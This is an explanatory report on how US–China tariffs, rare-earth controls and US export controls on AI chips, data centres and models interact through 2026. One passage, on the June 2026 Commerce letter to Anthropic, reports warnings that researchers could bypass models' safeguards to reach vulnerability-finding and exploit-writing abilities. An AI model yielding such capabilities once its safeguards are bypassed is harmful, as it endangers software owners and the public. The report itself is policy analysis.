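# How the US–China trade war and the competition over frontier AI shape each other

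## The two conflicts and how they came to be joined

The United States and China have been fighting a trade war since 2018. Over roughly the same period, companies in the two countries have competed to build the most capable artificial intelligence, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the American side and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Huawei on the Chinese side. The supply of physical goods connects the two conflicts. The US government restricts the sale to China of chips that AI developers need, and the Chinese government restricts the export of minerals that manufacturers of cars, weapons and chips need. The conflicts also matter to other countries, because the United States and China together produced 43 percent of the world's output in 2023, according to *The U.S.-China Trade Relationship*, a background paper from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

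### What it takes to build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets by training. In training, computers work through an enormous body of text one fragment (or "token") at a time, predicting the next one and adjusting the parameters slightly after each error.

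As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Most leading developers no longer publish their parameter and token counts, but Meta did for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion). The chip Meta used, Nvidia's H100, sustains about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so one chip would have needed about 3,000 years. With 16,000 of them, the most Meta used, the job takes around ten weeks.

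People in the field call this processing power compute. Developers also need it after training, because a model uses compute to produce every answer. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so fast memory and fast links between chips matter as well as raw speed. A developer without the best chips can link a larger number of weaker ones and pay more for electricity and engineering. Cutting off the best chips therefore slows a developer and raises its costs, but does not by itself stop it.

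No country makes these chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train AI models but has no factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Taiwan produces about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations gives that figure for all chips, but Taiwan's share of those is much lower. TSMC relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

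China's strength is in materials. It accounts for 60 percent of rare-earth production and nearly 90 percent of the processing of rare-earth magnets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Rare earths are 17 metals used in car motors, weapons and electronics. Most are fairly common in the ground but difficult to separate from one another. Each of these positions is a chokepoint, a step so concentrated that whoever controls it can halt production at later steps.

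### Tariffs and export controls

A tariff is a tax on imports. If the US puts a 25 percent tariff on a $1,000 Chinese machine, the American importer can still bring it in but must pay customs $250. The exporter may cut its price to absorb some of the tariff, but American companies bore most of the cost in the first years of the trade war, according to studies cited by the Council on Foreign Relations.

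An export control legally requires an exporter to hold a government licence before supplying a listed item, or access to it, to certain places or persons. Without a licence, the sale is illegal at any price, and the government normally collects no revenue. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. China has its own licensing system, which it has used for rare earths.

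In practice, tariffs and export controls can have similar effects. US tariffs on Chinese goods peaked at 145 percent in April 2025. At that rate, a $1,000 machine costs its importer $2,450, and for many products a tariff that high is close to a ban. Companies and smugglers also find ways around both measures. Inu Manak, a trade specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Chinese companies move production to countries such as Mexico and Vietnam and sell to Americans from there. Smugglers bring controlled chips into China.

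The larger difference between tariffs and export controls is the purpose governments give for them. Tariffs suit bargaining because their rates can move up or down by a few points. Officials have usually presented export controls as national security measures, which makes them awkward to trade for soybean purchases. The two also rest on separate laws, so the chip controls stayed in force when the US Supreme Court struck down President Donald Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026.

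### From tariffs to chips

Technology was part of the trade war from the start. In June 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) announced a 25 percent tariff on about $50 billion of Chinese imports containing "industrially significant technologies" (USTR, 2018). These included products linked to Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan to lead in advanced manufacturing. The tariff took effect on the first $34 billion of imports on 6 July. In USTR's *Statement By U.S. Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer on Section 301 Action* (2018), Lighthizer, then the Trade Representative, said the tariffs targeted goods that benefit from Chinese industrial policy and forced technology transfer, meaning pressure on foreign firms to hand over know-how.

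President Joe Biden kept most of those tariffs and added export controls that brought AI directly into the conflict. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. The agency's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) said the purpose was to limit China's access to high-end chips "used in military applications", and the law firm Thompson Hine (2022) noted that BIS named AI among the uses that concerned it. At a briefing a few days later, BIS also tied the rules to a broader goal that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had set out in September, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies (Arnold & Porter, 2022).

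Keeping chips out of Chinese weapons programmes is a limited aim, while keeping the largest possible lead over China has no obvious stopping point. Much of the later argument is about which aim the United States is actually pursuing. From Beijing, the second is hard to distinguish from holding back a commercial competitor. The United States replies that the same chips have military and commercial uses, so no rule can cleanly separate the two.

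China's response in 2025 joined the two conflicts for good. *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, written by Kelly and Hirson for the Asia Society, describes two flare-ups that followed the same course. In May 2025 the US government warned companies worldwide that using chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, violated US export controls, and China tightened its rare-earth licences. In September the United States broadened its export controls, and China answered with a much larger licensing regime for rare earths. Production lines in the United States and Europe had already shut down for lack of rare-earth magnets. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, that October, they suspended tariffs and export controls in a single deal.

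Kelly and Hirson conclude that the resulting calm depends on each side's ability to hurt the other, and that both governments are working to end their own vulnerability, which would remove the reason for restraint. Their forecast that the truce would hold into 2026, with periodic friction, has been right so far.

Trump and Xi settle the largest questions in person. Kelly and Hirson identify two main channels below the presidents: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent deals with Vice Premier He Lifeng on economic matters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio deals with Foreign Minister Wang Yi on security. Jamieson Greer, the current US Trade Representative, handles tariff policy. Members of Congress from both parties press for a harder line.

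Most of the tariff history below comes from Reuters' *How Trump and Xi went from tariff war to trade truce* (2026). Accounts of the three summits of 2026 come from Financial News' *U.S.-China Fact Sheet* (2026), CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
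| 6 July 2018 | The US puts a 25% tariff on about $34 billion of Chinese imports; China retaliates | USTR |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| January 2025 | The Chinese start-up DeepSeek releases a model that rivals leading American ones, reportedly at lower cost | Council on Foreign Relations |
| February–April 2025 | Tariffs climb to 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American goods; China curbs rare-earth exports | Reuters |
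| May 2025 | Talks in Geneva bring tariffs down to 30% and 10% for 90 days | Reuters |
| August 2025 | The US approves sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Council on Foreign Relations |
| October 2025 | China widens its rare-earth controls; Trump responds with a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software | Reuters |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi agree a one-year truce in Busan | Kelly and Hirson |
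| February 2026 | The US Supreme Court strikes down Trump's emergency tariffs; Trump brings in a temporary 10% global duty | Reuters |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing summit: the two sides announce a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment | Financial News; Reuters |
| July 2026 | The US imposes 12.5% tariffs on goods from 60 trading partners, including China | Reuters |
| Late September 2026 | Washington summit: the leaders extend the truce to 10 January 2027 and agree on a channel for AI-related incidents | AsiaOne; CBS News |
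| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit; a US rule further restricting Chinese access to AI chips takes effect the same day | AsiaOne |

The summits have done more to preserve the truce than to settle disputes over chips. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) limits the new Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods", which are unlikely to include advanced AI chips. The two governments therefore still formally separate technology controls from ordinary trade, even though they linked them in practice in 2025. After the Shenzhen meeting, Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported warm words but no resolution on AI chips or export controls. The Chinese government's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to AsiaOne.

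### AI nationalism

In 2018, years before the chip controls, the investor Ian Hogarth named the politics behind them in *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would produce "a new kind of geopolitics". He expected governments to see that AI could decide whether whole industries succeed or fail, change how wars are fought and speed up science, and to respond by protecting national champions, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for researchers.

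Hogarth listed nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly from the most to the least common. They range from funding research, through buying from domestic firms and blocking foreign investment, to nationalisation. Hogarth was right about states' motive and identified semiconductors as arguably the weakest link in China's strategy, but his list omits export controls, the instrument that has mattered most.

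Hogarth called the nationalism he was describing "a dangerous path". He hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good like GPS, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to keep people from using. In the meantime, he wanted smaller countries, including his own Britain, to protect their AI companies so that those countries would have a say.

Later writers have used the term "AI nationalism" more for a belief than for a forecast. The belief is that a country's AI firms serve the national interest and that policy should help them beat foreign rivals. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, identifies the 2021 report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as the purest expression of this view. In it, the commission declared that "we must win the AI competition".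 The introduction to the institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection on industrial policy in several countries, warns that governments are committing public money based on such narratives and that any claim to be advancing the public good needs scrutiny.

The definition contains two claims, and a person can hold one without the other. Someone may support chip controls on security grounds but doubt that what is good for American AI companies is good for Americans. The controls also fit awkwardly with the nationalist view, because they reduce the sales of Nvidia, clearly an American champion, in China, a very large market.

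### Where the two conflicts touch

Five channels carry pressure from one conflict to the other.

- Chips. US licences decide which processors Chinese developers can lawfully buy, and so affect how much compute they have. Since the H20 approval of August 2025, permission to sell has also been something that the US government can grant or withhold as relations change.

- Minerals. Rare-earth licences give the Chinese government a way to answer chip controls by hitting American factories. It has been slow to give that up: in November 2026, a year into the truce, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 escalation, AsiaOne reported.

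- Rented compute. A Chinese company can use advanced chips in another country's data centre over a network without owning or importing them, an arrangement known as remote access. Controls on shipping a chip to China do not catch this, and the rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit aims to close the gap.

- Models. A finished model crosses borders far more easily than a chip does. Chinese firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can run and modify, and American businesses use them; the Trump administration is considering a rule that would make US companies disclose when they do. Models also travel by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Kelly and Hirson expect that a Chinese breakthrough larger than DeepSeek's would increase pressure in Washington for tighter export controls.

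- Domestic politics. In the week of the Shenzhen summit a US senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. The administration had also begun closing loopholes in the chip rules after Jensen Huang, a Trump ally, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a personal scandal, AsiaOne reported (the company reinstated Huang within two weeks). Rivalry with China shapes arguments about regulating AI at home as well. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Hogarth quotes, had an answer ready on breaking up Facebook: it "strengthens Chinese companies". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. She found participants casting approaches to regulation other than their own as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

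## How US export controls work, from chips to models

A company that wants to send AI chips abroad must establish what the item is, how powerful it is, which country it is going to, who will use it and who owns that user. The answers determine whether the company needs a licence from BIS and how likely it is to get one. BIS has rewritten these tests several times since 2022, often because companies had found a lawful way to keep supplying Chinese customers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also applied export controls to two AI models.

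### Which chips need a licence

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS gives each kind of controlled item a code. Advanced chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

Many of these chips never pass through the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. BIS regulates them through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule can apply to a chip that a Chinese company designs, a Taiwanese company makes and a Malaysian company buys.

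BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this difference. Exporters calculate the score at every bit length the chip supports and use the highest, according to a guide to the 2023 rules from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

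Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. BIS counts speed without sparsity, which is half that, 1,979 trillion. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits, the chip runs half as fast, at 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is the same. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is about 36,000.

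The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, but only if their links to other chips were also fast. Nvidia responded with legal versions for China that had slower links. The H800, for example, calculated as fast as the H100 for AI but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 after concluding that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET.

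Buyers could still get around the rule by buying a larger number of weaker chips. BIS could have lowered the threshold to 1,600, but this alone would have covered gaming cards and discontinued data-centre chips that it did not want to control. It therefore added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A high density usually indicates a modern, energy-efficient chip. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

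Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a regular licence for restricted destinations if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips and the most powerful gaming chips face a lighter procedure, in which the exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days before shipping to China. BIS scores a circuit board as a whole, so sellers cannot avoid the controls by mounting several small chips on one board.

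Designers can aim just below any fixed threshold, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted under the 2023 limits too. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model, so a chip with a modest score can be more useful than you would expect from its score.

### Destination, owner and licence

In 2022 the chip controls applied only to China and Macau. A year later BIS extended them to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared that chips would reach China through them. BIS applies the strictest rules to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries in that group, including China, Iran and North Korea.

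The 2023 rule also required a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. BIS feared that Chinese companies would build data centres abroad and train their models there. It had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to stop evasion. The examples below, mostly from CSET, show how the rule treated different combinations of destination and owner.

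| Destination of an H100 | Buyer | Likely result under the 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Any company | Denied |
| Saudi Arabia | Subsidiary of Alibaba (Chinese) | Denied |
| Saudi Arabia | Subsidiary of OVHcloud (French) | Approved |
| Germany | Subsidiary of Tencent (Chinese) | Decided case by case |
| Germany | German company with no Chinese parent | No licence needed |

BIS long applied what the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) describes as a presumption of denial to most sales to China, so applicants had to persuade it not to refuse. Case-by-case review has no such presumption, which gives officials far more discretion. Since January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register, BIS has reviewed sales to China case by case for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is below both limits, while the B200 is well above the first.

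Exporters have to investigate their customers, because the law holds them responsible for what they know. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is likely, and one employee's knowledge counts as the whole firm's. The Entity List applies separately, regardless of a chip's total processing performance. A September 2025 rule extended the list to affiliates of listed companies, but the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).

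Some controls cover activities other than selling chips. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), Americans need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China, even if they ship nothing. Chinese chip designers who use American design software also need a licence to send the plans for a controlled chip to a foreign factory such as TSMC's.

That last control is hard for factories to apply. CSET notes that they had no tools to check an incoming design for its TPP or density and mostly relied on what customers told them. In 2023 BIS told factories to look more closely at any design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. In January 2025, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that an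 advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise.

One way to do so was to count transistors. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the limit for a finished chip without high-bandwidth memory would rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS also approved certain designers whose statements a factory could accept.

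Companies complained early on that the controls were too complex. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and published its replies with the 2023 revision. One commenter said that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and that other companies would block legitimate trade to be safe. BIS disagreed, but it simplified the calculations for chips.

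Another commenter warned that the controls might "boomerang" if China answered with trade restrictions of its own. BIS replied that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures" and that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. China did retaliate in 2025, with the rare-earth licences. BIS had not denied that this could happen, but believed the security benefit justified the risk. A shortage of magnets does not by itself show whether BIS was right.

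### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control the chip trade worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer and destination. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have faced caps on the computing power they could import, and arms-embargoed countries would have remained largely barred from buying the chips.

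The argument for a worldwide system was that chips can reach China through almost any country, so a list of risky countries will always be out of date. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* describes the rule's exception for smaller buyers, which allowed shipments of up to 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s.

BIS also controlled models for the first time, under a new code, 4E091. The control applied to the weights (parameters) of certain models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Open-weight models were exempt because anyone could already download them.

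Industry and several US allies protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS promised to repeal it formally and publish a replacement, but did neither for 18 months.

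The delay created uncertainty about an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. BIS had moved that requirement into a different part of the regulations when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. If it did not, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, for instance, could have bought chips that its parent in Hangzhou could not.

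BIS answered with guidance on Sunday 31 May 2026. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the licence requirement had applied all along, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's one concession was to let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide".

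Earlier that month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had found that the announcement of non-enforcement counted as a rule, so BIS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect, since the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. For about a year, the written regulations differed from the ones the government applied, and exporters had to guess at part of the difference.

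### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Even with the requirement for Chinese-owned companies in force, a Chinese company could still legally rent remote access to H100s that it was not free to buy. CSET pointed this out in 2023 and expected BIS to address it within a year or so, but BIS took three years.

Part of the difficulty was BIS's own legal position, given as advice in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not fully reverse it.

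BIS addressed the problem by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre rather than the rental. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies or others from arms-embargoed countries. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

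The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations on export applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define aggregate TPP as the sum of the individual chips' scores. An H100 scores 15,832, so a data centre can provide at most 757 of them without a licence. For the B200, the limit is 333.

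This is small by the standards of frontier AI. With 758 H100s, training Llama 3.1 would have taken about four years instead of about ten weeks. The threshold therefore covers much more than frontier training runs, including many smaller training jobs and the work of answering users' questions. BIS intends this, as it says it wants to prevent chips from being used to run advanced models as well as to train them.

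A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large job between providers. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share work as a single facility. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Slow links between the sites would make this a poor way to train a large model, but it would work better for running a trained one, since separate data centres can answer separate users.

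BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops or videos on social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. This could benefit companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. But the chips that run these systems can also train language models, and a cloud provider may struggle to tell what its customer is using them for.

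Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes assertions about whether some earlier rental arrangements were legal, which Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge.

Another part of the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence. BIS says buyers there pose a higher-than-normal risk of passing chips on to others. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This gives American firms a commercial advantage in those markets, since an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

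BIS also tightened the presumption that chip factories are making controlled chips. Designers in countries to which AI chip exports require a licence, and some designers with parent companies there, now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled. This is meant to give the US government more say over who can use advanced factories in third countries. The rule also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification code for model weights.

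Two other features of the rule tie it to the trade war. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include import restrictions, so a government that fails to police chip exports could lose some access to the American market. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). The Treasury also leads the economic talks with Beijing, which wants the rule relaxed.

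BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In 2023, the agency defended this practice by arguing that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. The disadvantage is that companies are already bound by a rule when they find its problems. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres.

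### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to AI models directly five months before it regulated rented chips. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chip sales to China, often before issuing a public rule.

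This letter was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving model access to any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The concern was hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which relies on press reports, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards. Bypassing them gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

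On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved use by American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The directive lasted 18 days, until the Commerce Department withdrew all of it on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

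It is unclear whether the letter was lawful. Export law covers "technology", defined as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter identified no such item. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, which someone can copy and carry abroad, whereas Commerce now treated the model itself as the controlled technology.

It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on remote access. Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, but they never receive the model. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that authority. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes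 write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The letter's worldwide scope is even harder to defend under one of the two legal grounds Commerce gave, a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Commerce could reasonably worry about those services getting a powerful hacking tool, and Mayer Brown accepts that public reports support the concern. But the regulation much less obviously justifies cutting off access for a Canadian accountant. The other ground, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, probably suits a worldwide control better, but Commerce would still have to show that the law covers a model or access to one.

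In the government's defence, it had been warned about a serious capability and had no law designed to deal with it. An ordinary rule takes months to write, while a letter can take effect the same day. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the letter, in which Commerce was responding to these models' hacking abilities rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. On that reading, Commerce could later publish technical criteria so that every developer knew which capabilities would trigger a control.

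Just Security reports that some observers suspected the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The suspicion was hard to disprove because Commerce had not published its criteria, so outsiders could not tell why it had chosen the company.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce has withdrawn the letter, so the court may never rule on that argument. BIS has also deleted its only export-control code for model weights, so its standing rules on AI now cover chips and the data centres that hold them. A developer therefore has no published threshold to check and, if its model alarms officials, could learn by letter that it needs a licence, as Anthropic did.

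## How tariffs, minerals and chip controls are traded against each other

The Busan truce of October 2025 covered soybeans, port fees, rare earths and an American security rule in a single bargain. It was possible because each government controls something the other country's companies cannot quickly buy elsewhere.

### Power over a hub

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observed that as networks of trade, finance and data grow, traffic tends to concentrate in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between the world's banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American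 and European pressure, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

The power to cut off a supply weakens as the target finds substitutes, and using that power gives the target a reason to look for them. Suppose a car maker holds two months' stock of magnets and would need six months to bring in another supplier. A cutoff would halt its production for four months. If the scare leads it to double its stock, a later cutoff would halt production for only two months.

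American leverage comes from the design of AI chips and the equipment for making them, which China would need many years to replace. ASML shipped its first prototype extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2006, but chips made with the technology reached the market in volume only around 2019. Knowing that the technology works should save Chinese engineers some time, but they have to rebuild a supply chain that drew on specialist firms in several countries.

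China's main strength in rare earths is refining. It had 91 percent of the world's refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Its share of mining is much lower, so new mines elsewhere help little unless someone also builds plants to separate the ore. Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in 2025 that a refinery takes about five years to build and a mine eight to ten.

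A rare earth cutoff also does damage faster than a chip cutoff. A factory without rare earth magnets stops within weeks. A Chinese AI developer that can no longer buy Nvidia's best chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually as newer models need more compute. Rare earths therefore give more leverage in a negotiation with a deadline a few weeks away, even if chips matter more over a decade.

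### China's mineral controls

China built up its mineral controls in steps, often in response to American tariffs or export controls. In 2023 it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and later for graphite and antimony. In December 2024, one day after BIS widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it put controls on seven rare earths.

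A licence requirement lets officials tighten or loosen exports without announcing a change of policy, because they can approve applications quickly, slowly or only for some buyers. Applicants must also say who will use the material and for what, so officials learn how foreign supply chains fit together. Licensing therefore gives a government both of the powers Farrell and Newman describe, which are cutting off supply (the "chokepoint effect") and gathering information (the "panopticon effect").

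### From the Affiliates Rule to the Busan deal

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. Until then, the Entity List generally covered only the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. According to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog, BIS wanted to stop controlled goods from reaching listed companies through subsidiaries, and to avoid having to find and list each one.

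The rule added up the stakes of different listed owners and then applied the terms of the most restricted one. Cleary Trade Watch gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a firm on BIS's list of military end users and 10 percent by a firm on the Entity List. Neither owner has half, but together they have 55 percent, so the rule applies. If the Entity List terms are stricter, they govern every controlled sale to the company, even though the Entity List firm owns only 10 percent of it.

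Exporters were liable even for honest mistakes. A seller who knew that a listed firm owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to determine the size of the stake, find an exemption or apply for a licence. The rule took effect immediately, with a 60-day grace period for some transactions.

BIS estimated in the Federal Register that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because a company that sees little chance of getting a licence may drop the customer without applying.

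The effects spread to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, was on the Entity List, so the rule applied to Nexperia too. The Dutch government took control of the company on 30 September, citing concerns about its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and car makers in several countries warned that they would run short of chips.

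On 9 October China announced its own, much larger set of controls. It added five rare earths to the seven it had controlled since April and restricted the technology for processing them. The controls also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

Two parts of the package closely resembled American law. China would require a licence for many goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of their value, much as BIS's foreign direct product rule applies to chips made in Taiwan. China would also, in principle, refuse licences to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries in which they held a stake of 50 percent or more. Drafting such a system takes longer than the ten days between the Affiliates Rule and China's announcement, so the rule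 probably explains the timing of the announcement better than China's decision to prepare the controls.

Trump replied the next day by threatening a further 100 percent tariff and controls on critical software. Three weeks later, both sides backed down in Busan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side promised, and TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported that Washington would also drop the 100 percent tariff.

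| Subject | What the governments agreed in Busan | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliates Rule | The US suspends it for a year | Still suspended, until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 mineral controls | China suspends them for a year | Still suspended, until 10 January 2027 |
| China's earlier mineral controls | China issues general licences for American users and their suppliers | Controls on seven rare earths remain in force |
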